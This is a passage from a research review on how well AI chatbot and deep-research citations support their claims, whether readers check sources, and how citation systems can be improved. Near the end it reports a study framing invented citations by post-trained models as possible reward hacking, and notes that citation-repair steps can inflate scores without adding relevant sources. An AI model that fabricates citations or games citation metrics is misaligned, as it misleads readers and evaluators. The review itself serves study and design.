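The judge may also have read too little of each page to find the supporting evidence. For the relevance test, the researchers cut pages to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Their paper doesn't mention a cut for the support test. If they made one there too, the judge would have failed any claim whose evidence came later on the page. The opening of a page usually reveals its topic but not every figure in it, so this cut alone could produce high relevance scores and low support scores. It could also exaggerate the effect of search depth if longer searches turn up longer documents.

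The researchers calibrated the support judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts. Even if people had agreed with 90 out of 100, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Split evenly across 14 models, the sample would include only four to seven verdicts per model, too few to show whether the judge was harsher on some models than others.

A strict judge could greatly understate how often citations support their claims. If it wrongly rejected 20% of good citations and wrongly accepted 5% of bad ones, the true rate of support would be about 96% instead of 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 57% instead of 47.7% for GPT-5.4. The audit probably overstates how often citations fail, but most of GPT-5.4's failures would remain at these error rates.

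### An audit that found far fewer failures

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, reached a much more favourable result. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an overview. A language model split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the text of the pages that its overview cited. It gave 98,020 claims one of five labels:

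| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page supports it | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that the researchers counted as unsupported. Omission was the main fault. One overview said tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket seller that none of its cited pages mentioned. Contradictions were rarer but could be more misleading. One overview said the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

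Some of these failures came from the test itself. The researchers didn't read cited pages on social media and video sites, so they missed any support there. If those pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly because weather pages had changed before the researchers saved them.

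The true share of unsupported claims could also be higher than 11.0%. Two people checked 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts overstated the support, and one of them was among the 20 "clear" verdicts. If one in 20 of all the "clear" claims had no support, the share would be about 15%.

Xu and colleagues found that the sources' credibility was largely independent of whether they supported the claims. A chatbot could therefore cite more reputable websites and still misrepresent them. But this is weaker evidence against blaming search than it appears, because the credibility scores are for whole websites. If search returns a page that lacks the needed fact, it has failed even if the page is from a highly credible news site.

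### Why the audits give such different rates

The main difference is probably what counted as support in each audit. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, and the typical overview cited eight pages. Onweller and colleagues, who audited reports, checked each claim only against the citations attached to it. A claim supported by one cited page but linked to another would pass the first test and fail the second. Xu and colleagues also accepted vague support, while Onweller and colleagues counted uncertain cases as failures.

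The answers also differed. Half of the trending searches were about sport, and a short summary of a recent match is easier to source than a long research report.

Results vary widely even for Google's overviews alone. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, found that cited sources supported only 67% of claims in overviews for difficult factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Oumi gave its own judge model only the passages that the overviews' links pointed to, so the model would miss any support elsewhere on the page. Oumi checked the model's judgments by hand on a small sample. Xu and colleagues read whole pages, which is closer to what a careful reader could do.

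| Audit | Answers tested | What the judge compared | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews for trending searches | Each claim with all pages the overview cited | 89.0% |
| Oumi | AI Overviews for difficult factual questions | Each claim with the linked passages | 67% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Research reports from 14 models | Each claim with each of its own citations | 24% to 77% |

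Agnoli and colleagues audited health overviews and found that sources supported even fewer of the cited statements, 56.7% of those they could check. In Xu and colleagues' health category, the figure was 94.8%. The same product can therefore look excellent or poor on similar subjects, depending on the questions and the scoring. Results for research systems also vary. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that in another test, FACT, citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent and 94% for Claude with search.

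An audit's result also depends on whether it counts claims or whole answers. In Xu and colleagues' data, 89% of claims had support, but only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, since the average overview made 13 claims and any one of them could lack support. Oumi's figure for whole overviews is similar, although the two audits disagree much more about single claims. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 56% of the correct answers lacked full support after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, up from 37%, which leaves 44% with full support.

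### Tracing a mistake back to its step

A finished report doesn't show where a mistake began. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked inside three open-source research systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each divides the work among several agents, which are language models with separate jobs. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes, and an orchestrator puts together the final report.

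Tracing starts with a sentence in the report that lacks support. A model judge compares the sentence with the material the orchestrator received. If the orchestrator invented the information or lost the citation, the judge attributes the error to the orchestrator and stops. Otherwise, the judge moves back to the agent that supplied the information and repeats the test, until it finds a mistake or reaches a web page.

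| System | Claims with support | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were invented information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most of AI-Q's other errors involved citations that the orchestrator lost or left incomplete. In one case, the researcher's notes included a claim that Berkshire Hathaway would keep most of its major holdings whatever their price, with a link to the company's 1992 letter to shareholders. The orchestrator repeated the claim without the link.

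Errors could also start earlier and gain real citations later. AI-Q's searcher wrote that a US Space Force office would share tracking data with NASA and others, a claim that appeared in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated it with links to real articles, and the orchestrator put it in the report.

The agents handled one page much better than several. Those that summarised or quoted a single page made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the samples tested. AI-Q's searcher, which summarised several pages together, made mistakes in 62.0%, and its researcher in 70.8%. This fits the idea that models lose track of sources when they combine them, although AI-Q's researcher also ran on a much weaker model than its orchestrator.

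However, the method can't attribute an error to the search for missing a page, because it judges each agent only on what it received. If the orchestrator never received the right page and answered from memory, the mistake counts against the orchestrator. Tracing backwards also makes the last agent more likely to be found at fault, since the judge stops at the first fault it finds. The analysis covered 20 questions, and the judge's labels matched people's for 76% of 50 sentences.

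Two changes to AI-Q provide more direct evidence. Across 50 questions, replacing the researcher's notes with extracts from the cited pages raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Neither change improved the search engine. The gains in recall are only slightly larger than their standard errors of three to four points, so the evidence for them is modest.

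AI-Q's orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2, which supported only 58.8% of its claims in Onweller and colleagues' audit. Both studies used questions from the same benchmark, DeepResearch Bench. The software around a model and the way researchers score its citations can evidently change its results a lot.

### The right page, but too little of it

Sometimes the search finds the right page but passes only a short extract to the model. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested this with a research agent small enough to run on a personal device. The researchers gave it either the pages its search had found or the correct pages, and showed it 400 or 1,500 characters of each. The table shows how often cited pages supported their claims:

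| Pages given to the model | 400 characters per page | 1,500 characters per page |
|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 45% | 58% |
| Correct pages | 37% | 58% |

Replacing the search results with the correct pages didn't improve support, but showing the model more text did. Perhaps the first 400 characters of the correct pages rarely contained the necessary fact, so the model had to answer without it.

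Search still affected whether the agent cited the best evidence. When it used its own search results, it cited only about 40% of the correct sources, and giving it more text barely changed this. An agent can therefore support its claims with mediocre pages while missing better ones.

This experiment comes closest to separating searching from writing, but larger models may behave differently. Even 1,500 characters is only about 250 words, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model reads whole pages. A model might do better with more text from each page, but more pages might confuse it, as seems to have happened in the search-depth experiment.

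### Citations added after the fact

Wallat and colleagues tested how often a model post-rationalises, meaning it forms its answer first and adds a citation afterwards. They used Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents, and took their questions from real Google searches.

The model first answered each question from five passages and cited them. The researchers then copied a few words from a cited statement into a different passage and asked the question again. The added words were usually a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", with no supporting context. If the model now cited the altered passage for the statement, it was probably matching words instead of identifying where the information came from.

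The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

These figures need a comparison with what the model would have cited anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control in a test of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. For passages already cited elsewhere in the answer, the model cited the altered version between 79% and 90% of the time, but it cited the unaltered version every time, so the high rates are not evidence that the added words caused the citations. Counting only citations for the copied statement reduced the effect to between 11% and 20%.

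A cleaner test used relevant passages that the model had not cited. When the researchers added words to these passages, the model cited them for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3% on a set using other web pages. In one example, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the cartoon instead, although the article was still there.

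Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may just be following its instruction to cite the passages, since the altered passage does contain the words. They haven't checked by hand how often this explains the switch. The test shows that citations can follow matching words, but it doesn't prove that the answer came from memory.

The researchers also tested three versions of the model that developers had trained with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. This makes sense because the rewards didn't depend on whether the citations were right. All four models worked from fixed passages, so the training might still make a difference when models run their own searches.

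The altered-fact test by Abbas and colleagues provides clearer evidence of models answering from memory. The researchers had removed the original fact from every passage, so when a model still gave that fact, the passage it cited couldn't support the claim. The search step had supplied passages that answered the question, so these failures happened in the writing.

### Squaring the news test with the research reports

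The news test scored answers, while the research audit scored citations. According to Suzgun and colleagues, almost a third of the news errors came from pages with different details, which the chatbots generally reported faithfully. An answer that faithfully reports such a page would fail the news test but pass a citation check.

The tasks also differed. A news question asks for one recent detail, so the model mainly has to find the right page. A research report may combine dozens of pages, and the model has to keep track of which page each fact came from. In the search-depth experiment, both models supported about 80% of their claims when they made only two tool calls, which is closer to the work a news question requires.

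The search therefore seems to cause most wrong answers about recent news, while most unsupported citations in long reports probably arise after the search. There is less evidence about Google's overviews, because outsiders can't see which passages the model received.

An experiment could settle this by giving a current model questions for which people had already found good sources. In some runs, the model would use only its own search results, and in others the researchers would add those sources. They would also vary whether the model received extracts or whole pages, and whether it wrote a short answer or a long report. People would then check each claim against the full text of the cited page.

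If adding good sources to the model's input removed most of the unsupported citations, the search would be the main problem. If many remained, researchers could check whether other pages in the input supported the claims. A match on another page would suggest that the model had mixed up its sources. If no page supported a claim, the model may have written it from memory or misread a page. Comparing short answers with long reports would show whether support falls in long reports because the model has more pages to track or because it makes more claims.

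## Do readers check sources, and which displays help them?

An unsupported citation does less harm if the reader opens the page and notices the problem. Getting chatbots to name more sources would therefore help by itself if readers usually check them, but if readers rarely do, the extra sources may only raise their trust in answers, including wrong ones.

To catch a bad citation, a reader has to open it and then spot the fault:

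*Share of bad citations caught = share that readers open × share of those where they notice the fault*

If readers opened 5% of bad citations and noticed the fault in 80% of those, they would catch 4% of bad citations. Making every fault obvious on the opened page would raise this only to 5%, while getting readers to open twice as many citations would raise it to 8%. Showing the evidence next to the claim might work better than either, because readers wouldn't have to open anything.

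### How often people open cited links

The best measurements come from the US Pew Research Center, which tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made nearly 69,000 Google searches, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. When the results page had an AI Overview, people clicked one of its sources on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% when there was no overview. Some of that difference could come from the kinds of search that produce overviews.

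*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same percentages and explains how the researchers counted clicks. They included only the first three links in each overview, so the true rate is probably above 1%. If the overviews in Pew's data averaged 8.5 sources, like the health overviews in Agnoli and colleagues' audit, and people clicked every link equally often, the rate would be:

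*1% × 8.5 ÷ 3 = 2.8%*

Even that is probably too high, because people tend to click the first few links most.

Click rates don't measure all checking, however. Someone who doubts an answer may run another search instead of clicking a source, and someone looking up a shop's opening hours has little reason to check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who used chatbots at least once a month. 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said never and 14 said always. Two of the most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's own sources.

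The survey and the browsing data can both be right, since a person who checks sources for one answer in fifty can truthfully say they sometimes check. People may also overstate how often they check because it sounds responsible.

### Sixteen researchers at work

Academic researchers should be among the most careful readers, because they are trained to check sources and their work depends on it. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 11 PhD students and five postdoctoral researchers use chatbots for their own research. The participants each worked for 30 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered questions. They didn't know beforehand that the study was about verification.

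Nine of the 16 participants said they didn't trust chatbots, but they often put off checking or skipped it. Six postponed it until they needed the information for work such as a paper or thesis. This saves time if they discard most of what they read, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. Six participants noticed mistakes and accepted them without looking further, usually because the mistake didn't matter for the task. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of GPT-4 and carried on, but she did check where the paper's data came from because she needed to know that.

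People who knew a subject noticed when something looked wrong and went to the source, while those new to it often accepted what they read. The readers who most needed to check therefore saw the fewest reasons to. One successful check could also discourage further checks. For example, a participant who had confirmed one quotation didn't check the next two.

When the researchers did try to check, the chatbots made it difficult:

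- Some links led to missing or unrelated pages, and one participant received invented references.
- Titles often looked relevant when the papers weren't, which the participants could discover only by opening them.
- Chatbots reworded their sources, so searching a paper for the chatbot's phrase could fail. One participant searched for "mind perception theory", found nothing, and got a match only after deleting "theory".
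- Some answers cited up to five sources in the text but listed far more at the end, in one case 33.

One chatbot gave the page number of a quotation in a document the participant had uploaded, but this was rare. None of the participants who used Gemini tried its double-check feature. The study was too small to estimate how often researchers check, and most participants used versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced. It is most useful as evidence that even motivated readers lose time finding the right sentence after they open a source.

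### Right and wrong answers, with and without sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources improve people's judgement, which watching people work can't show. Each of the 308 participants, all in the United States, answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions after seeing an answer to each from a fictional chatbot called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil.

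Theta was right half the time, though the participants didn't know this. Some of its answers included an explanation, some had three clickable sources, some had both and some had neither. Every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The table shows how often participants then gave the correct answer themselves:

| What Theta showed | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
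|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources were more useful because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the second and fourth rows are closest to ordinary use. Between those rows, adding sources raised users' accuracy by 1.7 percentage points when Theta was right and 5.9 points when it was wrong. Even the larger gain, taken alone, could be due to chance. If a chatbot were right 90% of the time, these figures imply that users would be right 72.1% of the time with an explanation alone, 74.2% with an explanation and sources, and 69.2% with sources alone. Sources alone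 would be the better choice only if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a source, while 45 clicked one every time they could. People opened at least one source in 25.8% of the cases where they could. That is far above Pew's 1%, but these participants were paid, had been told they could click the links, and hadn't asked the questions themselves. The rate was 63.8% in an earlier study by the same team, in which 16 people thought aloud on a video call, so people seem to check more when someone is watching.

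When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had none. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect more careful people clicking more. Still, 63% of those who opened a source got the question wrong, perhaps because the page didn't settle it or they missed the sentence that answered it.

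One drawback of adding sources was that, when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, they raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Some of that confidence was justified because more people rejected the wrong answer, but 68% still accepted it.

Kim and colleagues got these results with good sources. They found that the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one had a fair chance of finding the truth. They suspect that poor sources could do harm by making answers look more trustworthy, but in the random-citation experiment described earlier, such sources raised trust only slightly, if at all.

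### Four ways to show the same sources

If many people ignore links, a different layout might get more of them to click. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) randomly assigned 372 people to one of four displays. Participants used a chatbot to research a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and wrote a short essay. They had to exchange at least four messages with the chatbot and cite at least four sources.

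The displays contained the same details (title, website and a snippet of text) in different places. The table also gives the average number of times a participant opened a source to read it, and the total time spent reading:

| Display | Where the details appeared | Reading sessions | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | In a closed list above the answer | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | In a card that popped up over the citation | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
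| Footer | In an open list below the answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Aligned sidebar | Beside the text, level with the citation | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

People read the most when the display hid the most detail about its citations, though a few heavy readers pulled the averages up. With the details hidden, clicking a citation was the quickest way to find out what it was, while a preview may have satisfied people's curiosity. Developers who judge a display by clicks could therefore reject one that gives readers what they need without a click.

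He and Liu had a language model score the essays for critical thinking, including how well they combined sources. The best display depended on how many citations the chatbot gave. With few citations, essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with the collapsible list, and people found the sidebar less useful. As citations increased, essays written with the sidebar improved, while those written with the other displays mostly stayed level or got worse. He and Liu think the sidebar saves readers from remembering which source said what.

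Their statistical model gives a rough break-even point. For the overall score, the sidebar started 0.36 points behind the collapsible list and gained 0.02 points with each citation:

*0.36 ÷ 0.02 = 18 citations*

Because the published figures are rounded, the break-even point could be from about 14 to 24 citations. If the model counted citations across the whole conversation, most participants were probably past that point, since they saw an average of about 26 citations over about five answers. Real answers can have more citations each. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, found a median of 10 to 12 citations per English answer from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Two such answers would reach 18.

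The result is promising but needs repeating. He and Liu assigned the displays at random but not the number of citations, which depended partly on what people asked. Someone who asked more probing questions may have received more citations and also written a better essay, although that alone wouldn't explain why the benefit was larger with the sidebar. They also tested several kinds of critical thinking, which makes it more likely that a benefit appeared by chance. The experiment didn't test whether people who wrote good essays would also notice an unsupported citation.

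Trust in the chatbot didn't differ measurably between the displays. He and Liu take this as a sign that designers can make sources more prominent without putting users off.

### Confidence labels and source icons

A chatbot could tell readers how far to trust an answer instead of asking them to investigate. An early experiment, from 2024, tested explanations of an answer's source, the system's confidence and its limitations. Users gave lower ratings when the explanations were poor, but their ratings hardly reflected the quality of the answer. The results on how to present the explanations were inconclusive.

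Warren and colleagues ran a much larger test in June 2025, with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with one of six displays:

- no indicator
- a "high" or "low" confidence label
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- a row of source icons
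- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree"

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63, even though one wrong answer gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Source icons and plain confidence labels led to slightly more trust than percentages did, but the type of indicator explained less than 1% of the variation in any rating.

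These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. That is only a minor criticism of the indicators, because people who know whether an answer is right no longer need them. A bigger limitation is that the researchers assigned high and low confidence labels at random to both right and wrong answers. The experiment could therefore show how the labels affected people's impressions, but not whether accurate labels would help. The source icons were part of a picture, so participants couldn't open them.

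The team's interviews with eight users, all under 30, suggest why confidence scores are risky. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant how much of the answer came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Another risk is that people in the experiment lost more trust when a confident answer turned out to be wrong.

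The interviewees preferred sources attached to particular claims, with extracts from the cited pages, because extracts make checking easier. Warren and colleagues didn't test that design in the experiment.

### Showing the steps behind a number

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, came closer to testing it, using claims about data. Their chatbot analyses records of how visitors move through a website, and its citations lead to calculations instead of web pages. For example, it might report that 31.3% of an online shop's South African mobile visitors abandoned their shopping. Moving the mouse over the number opens a panel with the calculation: 67.3% added something to their cart and 36% reached the checkout, a difference of 31.3%.

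In each of two experiments, 90 people who worked with data rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 to +3. A third of them saw only the statements, a third also saw the computer code behind them, and a third saw the citation panels. Every statement in the first experiment was correct, and both code and panels made people rate them as more accurate. In the second, four of the ten were wrong:

| What people saw | Correct statements | Wrong statements |
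|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statement and code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Statement and citation panel | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the correct ones when they were shown no evidence, but clearly told the two apart when they were shown the panels. This difference was the largest effect in any of these experiments.

However, besides showing evidence, the panels marked each error in red, both in the statement and in the panel, and the researchers had made sure that the marks were always right. People may simply have believed the marks. Separating the two effects would have required a fourth group who saw the panels without the marks. The panels were also already open, so the results can't show whether people would have opened them. Law and colleagues caution that they measured perceived accuracy, not whether people made better decisions.

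### Rules for designers

These studies support placing sources close to the claims they are meant to back. The academics struggled to connect answers to long source lists, and He and Liu's sidebar did well when there were many citations. But the experimental evidence comes from one study, and it suggests that a sidebar can get in the way when there are few citations. For a short answer with two citations, an ordinary link after each claim is probably enough.

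Showing the supporting passage is probably the most useful change. Readers would not have to search the source for reworded phrases, which some of the academics failed to find, and the interviewees asked for this display. It has the least direct evidence, though, because none of these experiments compared a link alone with the same link plus the relevant passage from the web page. The software should copy the passage directly from the page, because a model could misquote it.

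The passage also has to cover the whole claim. In the caffeine example, a passage giving only the 200mg limit could seem to confirm that two cups of any coffee are fine, although the rest of the HSE page contradicts this.

Marking claims that lack support could help readers decide where to look. Law and colleagues' experiment is the only one here that tested anything similar, but its red marks showed contradictions with the data, not claims without a source. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 29 people said they went against Theta's answer when it gave no sources, so some readers already treat a missing source as a warning. A visible mark might prompt others to do the same. But marking would depend on reliable automatic checking, and a system that missed bad citations could lead readers to trust every unmarked claim.

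The case against showing a bare confidence score is reasonable and rests mainly on Warren and colleagues' interviews. A developer who shows one should explain what the number measures, and could also make clear that nobody has checked the answer.

Adding links does not replace any of this, because readers already open few of them and each new link gives them more to check.

### A trial with real users

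All these experiments used paid participants and tasks that the researchers had set. A developer could find out much more by randomly giving users of a real chatbot one of four displays for several months:

1. a list of links below the answer
2. links beside the claims
3. links beside the claims, with the supporting passages
4. the same as the third, with marks on claims that lack support

The main measure should be whether people believe the right claims. After some answers, the chatbot could ask users who had agreed to take part whether they thought a particular claim was true and whether its source supported it. Independent checkers would check the claim against the full source. Researchers would not need to plant errors, because audits find plenty of unsupported claims in ordinary answers. They would count how often users accepted unsupported claims and how often they wrongly rejected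 supported ones, because a display that made people doubt everything would not help them.

Clicks would be a useful second measure. If people open a source for 1% of answers, detecting a rise to 1.5% would take roughly 7,700 answers per display, and more if each user contributed several. A popular chatbot could collect that many in a day, but the trial should run for months because people may explore a new display at first and then ignore it, or come to rely on the marks and stop reading the passages.

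If the third display reduced clicks but helped people reject more unsupported claims, developers would know that passages can replace links. If only the fourth display helped, most readers would probably need the system to check claims for them.

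## Can citations be checked or built in before the reader sees the answer?

Most readers don't open cited pages, so a system that checks citations itself could protect them better than extra links would. It can act before, while, or after the model writes the answer. Developers can also train a model to cite sources that support its claims.

The coffee question is a useful test for each remedy. A remedy should stop the chatbot from saying "two cups of coffee a day are fine" with a link to the HSE page, where the limit is one cup if the coffee is filtered.

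### Choosing the passages first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, had a model choose its evidence before writing anything. Their method has three steps:

1. The model copies relevant passages from the documents. The software looks for each passage in the original text and drops any it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
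3. It writes one sentence at a time, using that sentence's group and the sentences already written.

The passages in each group become the citation for the sentence written from them. For the coffee question, the model might copy the 200mg limit and the line about instant and filtered coffee, then write one sentence from both. The reader would see those two passages instead of a link to the whole page.

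The researchers compared this method with a prompt that had the same model, Gemini, cite whole documents as it wrote. People then rated whether the cited text fully supported each sentence:

| Task | What the model cited | Sentences with full support | Time to check an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Chosen passages | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Answering questions | Whole documents | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
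| Summarising several documents | Chosen passages | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Summarising several documents | Whole documents | 89.3% | 47 seconds |

Checking took roughly half as long because there was much less to read. For the questions, the cited text averaged 48 tokens per sentence, compared with 2,153 when the model cited whole documents.

The lower support in summaries is less serious than it looks. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the details missing from the chosen passages were often in the same sentence of the source or the next one. The model could still see the surrounding text while writing, so it sometimes added details from outside those passages. If the partially supported sentences counted as supported, the score for summaries would rise to about 88%, close to the score for whole documents.

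This method makes it hard to cite a passage that doesn't exist, but the answer depends on what the model copies in the first step. If the model copies only the line with the 200mg limit, it may leave out the difference between instant and filtered coffee, or fill the gap from its weights. The method also needs several calls to the model, which makes it slower and more expensive than writing the answer in one go.

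### Pointing to the source while writing

A model can instead write its answer and citations together. This takes only one pass, but *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that the method relies on the model following instructions for formatting citations.

Anthropic's Citations feature, which it released to developers in January 2025, gives some of the work of citing to software. The software splits the supplied documents into sentences. It copies each quotation from the document, so the model can't misquote it. For a plain text document, the answer also includes the character positions where each cited passage starts and ends, which a developer can use to highlight the passage for the reader.

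The model still matches passages to claims, so it could attach an exact quotation of the 200mg limit to the claim that two cups of any coffee are fine.

### Looking for support afterwards

A system can also write first and search for evidence later. RARR, an influential method from 2023, turns the claims in a draft into questions, searches for answers, and compares what it finds with the draft. If the evidence contradicts a claim, a model edits that part of the draft and tries to leave the rest unchanged.

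Such a system might check the claim "two cups of coffee a day are fine" by searching for how much caffeine a cup of coffee contains. If it found the HSE page, it could change the claim to "two cups of instant coffee or one cup of filtered coffee" and add the link. But it might instead find a blog that makes the same mistake, and it would then leave the claim unchanged and cite the blog.

Citations added this way are less likely to be faithful, because a claim that needed no correction didn't come from the page now attached to it.

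Finding the right source is difficult, and researchers have trained models to do it. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained a model with about 4 billion weights in a search environment from an earlier system, CiteGuard. The model reads a passage from a paper, with the citation missing, then searches for candidate papers and picks one. Its reward depends only on whether it picks the paper the author cited.

That reward is easy to calculate but treats the author's choice of citation as always right. Another paper might support the passage just as well, or the author might have chosen poorly. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes an estimate that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error, though many of these errors are probably in details such as page numbers.

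Repairing references can raise a system's score without making its claims easier to check. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* compared six medical research systems. Adding a step to verify and repair citations raised the best system's "citation integrity" score from 40.0 to 90.9 and its overall score from 68.9 to 81.8. But according to a review on PREreview, a site for commenting on preprints, the study checked only whether the replacement references existed in the databases Crossref or PubMed, not whether they were relevant to the claims.

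The objection is strong. A system could replace every invented paper with a real one on an unrelated subject and still improve its score. Rao and colleagues' link checker has the same limitation.

### Comparing the two times for citing

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared adding citations while writing an answer with adding them afterwards. They tested four methods of each kind on four datasets, and all but one of the methods used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

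Their main measures need some care. "Correctness" combines the share of citations that match the dataset's reference list with the share of that list the system found. "Coverage" is the share of the listed citations that appear in the answer. The table gives the results for the most advanced method of each kind:

| Dataset | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
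|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 20.5% | 42.2% | 37.2% | 74.8% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12.1% | 11.5% | 65.2% | 78.2% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27.2% | 25.9% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 93.7% | 76.6% | 27.2% | 74.4% |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that adding citations after writing consistently gives more coverage, while citing during writing gives more precision, but only one of the four datasets, FEVER, shows this trade-off clearly. On FEVER, the method that cited during writing had perfect precision but covered about a quarter of the listed citations. On ALCE, citing afterwards scored higher on both measures, and on the other two datasets correctness was almost the same for both approaches.

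It is also unclear what coverage measures. The paper defines it almost the same way as recall, yet one method had 28% recall and 99% coverage on the scientific papers.

Two librarians rated samples of the answers. They found every claim supported in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written in. They also marked 37% of the first group and 41% of the second as containing hallucinated citations, but that label also covered real sources outside the dataset's list, so the share with invented references could be much lower.

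The paper recommends adding citations after the answer is written for high-stakes uses such as medicine, and citing while writing for strict fact-checking. That recommendation is tentative because nearly all the results come from one small model. A developer could also combine the two methods by having the model cite as it writes and then checking each citation.

The researchers' other main finding is that retrieval improves citations more than the choice of when to cite does. When models cited while writing, adding retrieval raised correctness on FEVER from 27.2% to 76.9%. But when they cited afterwards, adding retrieval lowered correctness on ALCE from 88.1% to 34.0%, a large exception that the paper doesn't explain.

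### Rewarding support during training

Telling a chatbot to cite its sources can lead it to invent more citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. Post-trained models, which are trained further after pretraining, invented citations at a rate of 56.7%, compared with 4.8% for base models. Asking for citations raised the rate by 41.5 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models.

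A third of the questions had no correct citation, and another third had only obscure ones, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Naboulsi also trained a program to judge answers only by surface features of their citations. It rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations.

These results fit the view that chatbots learn to look well sourced, but Naboulsi doesn't claim to have proved it. The post-trained models may have just been better at following an instruction to cite something. Proving it would require changing the reward during training.

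Developers can change the reward by scoring whether citations support their claims. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, did this with an open research agent that has 8 billion weights. It first learned from about 16,000 examples of GPT-5 doing research. It then practised on about 9,000 questions, some of them from *Search Arena*, the site where voters had rewarded irrelevant citations. This time a language model scored the answers against rubrics, which are specific criteria written for each question:

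*Rubric score = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of the positive weights*

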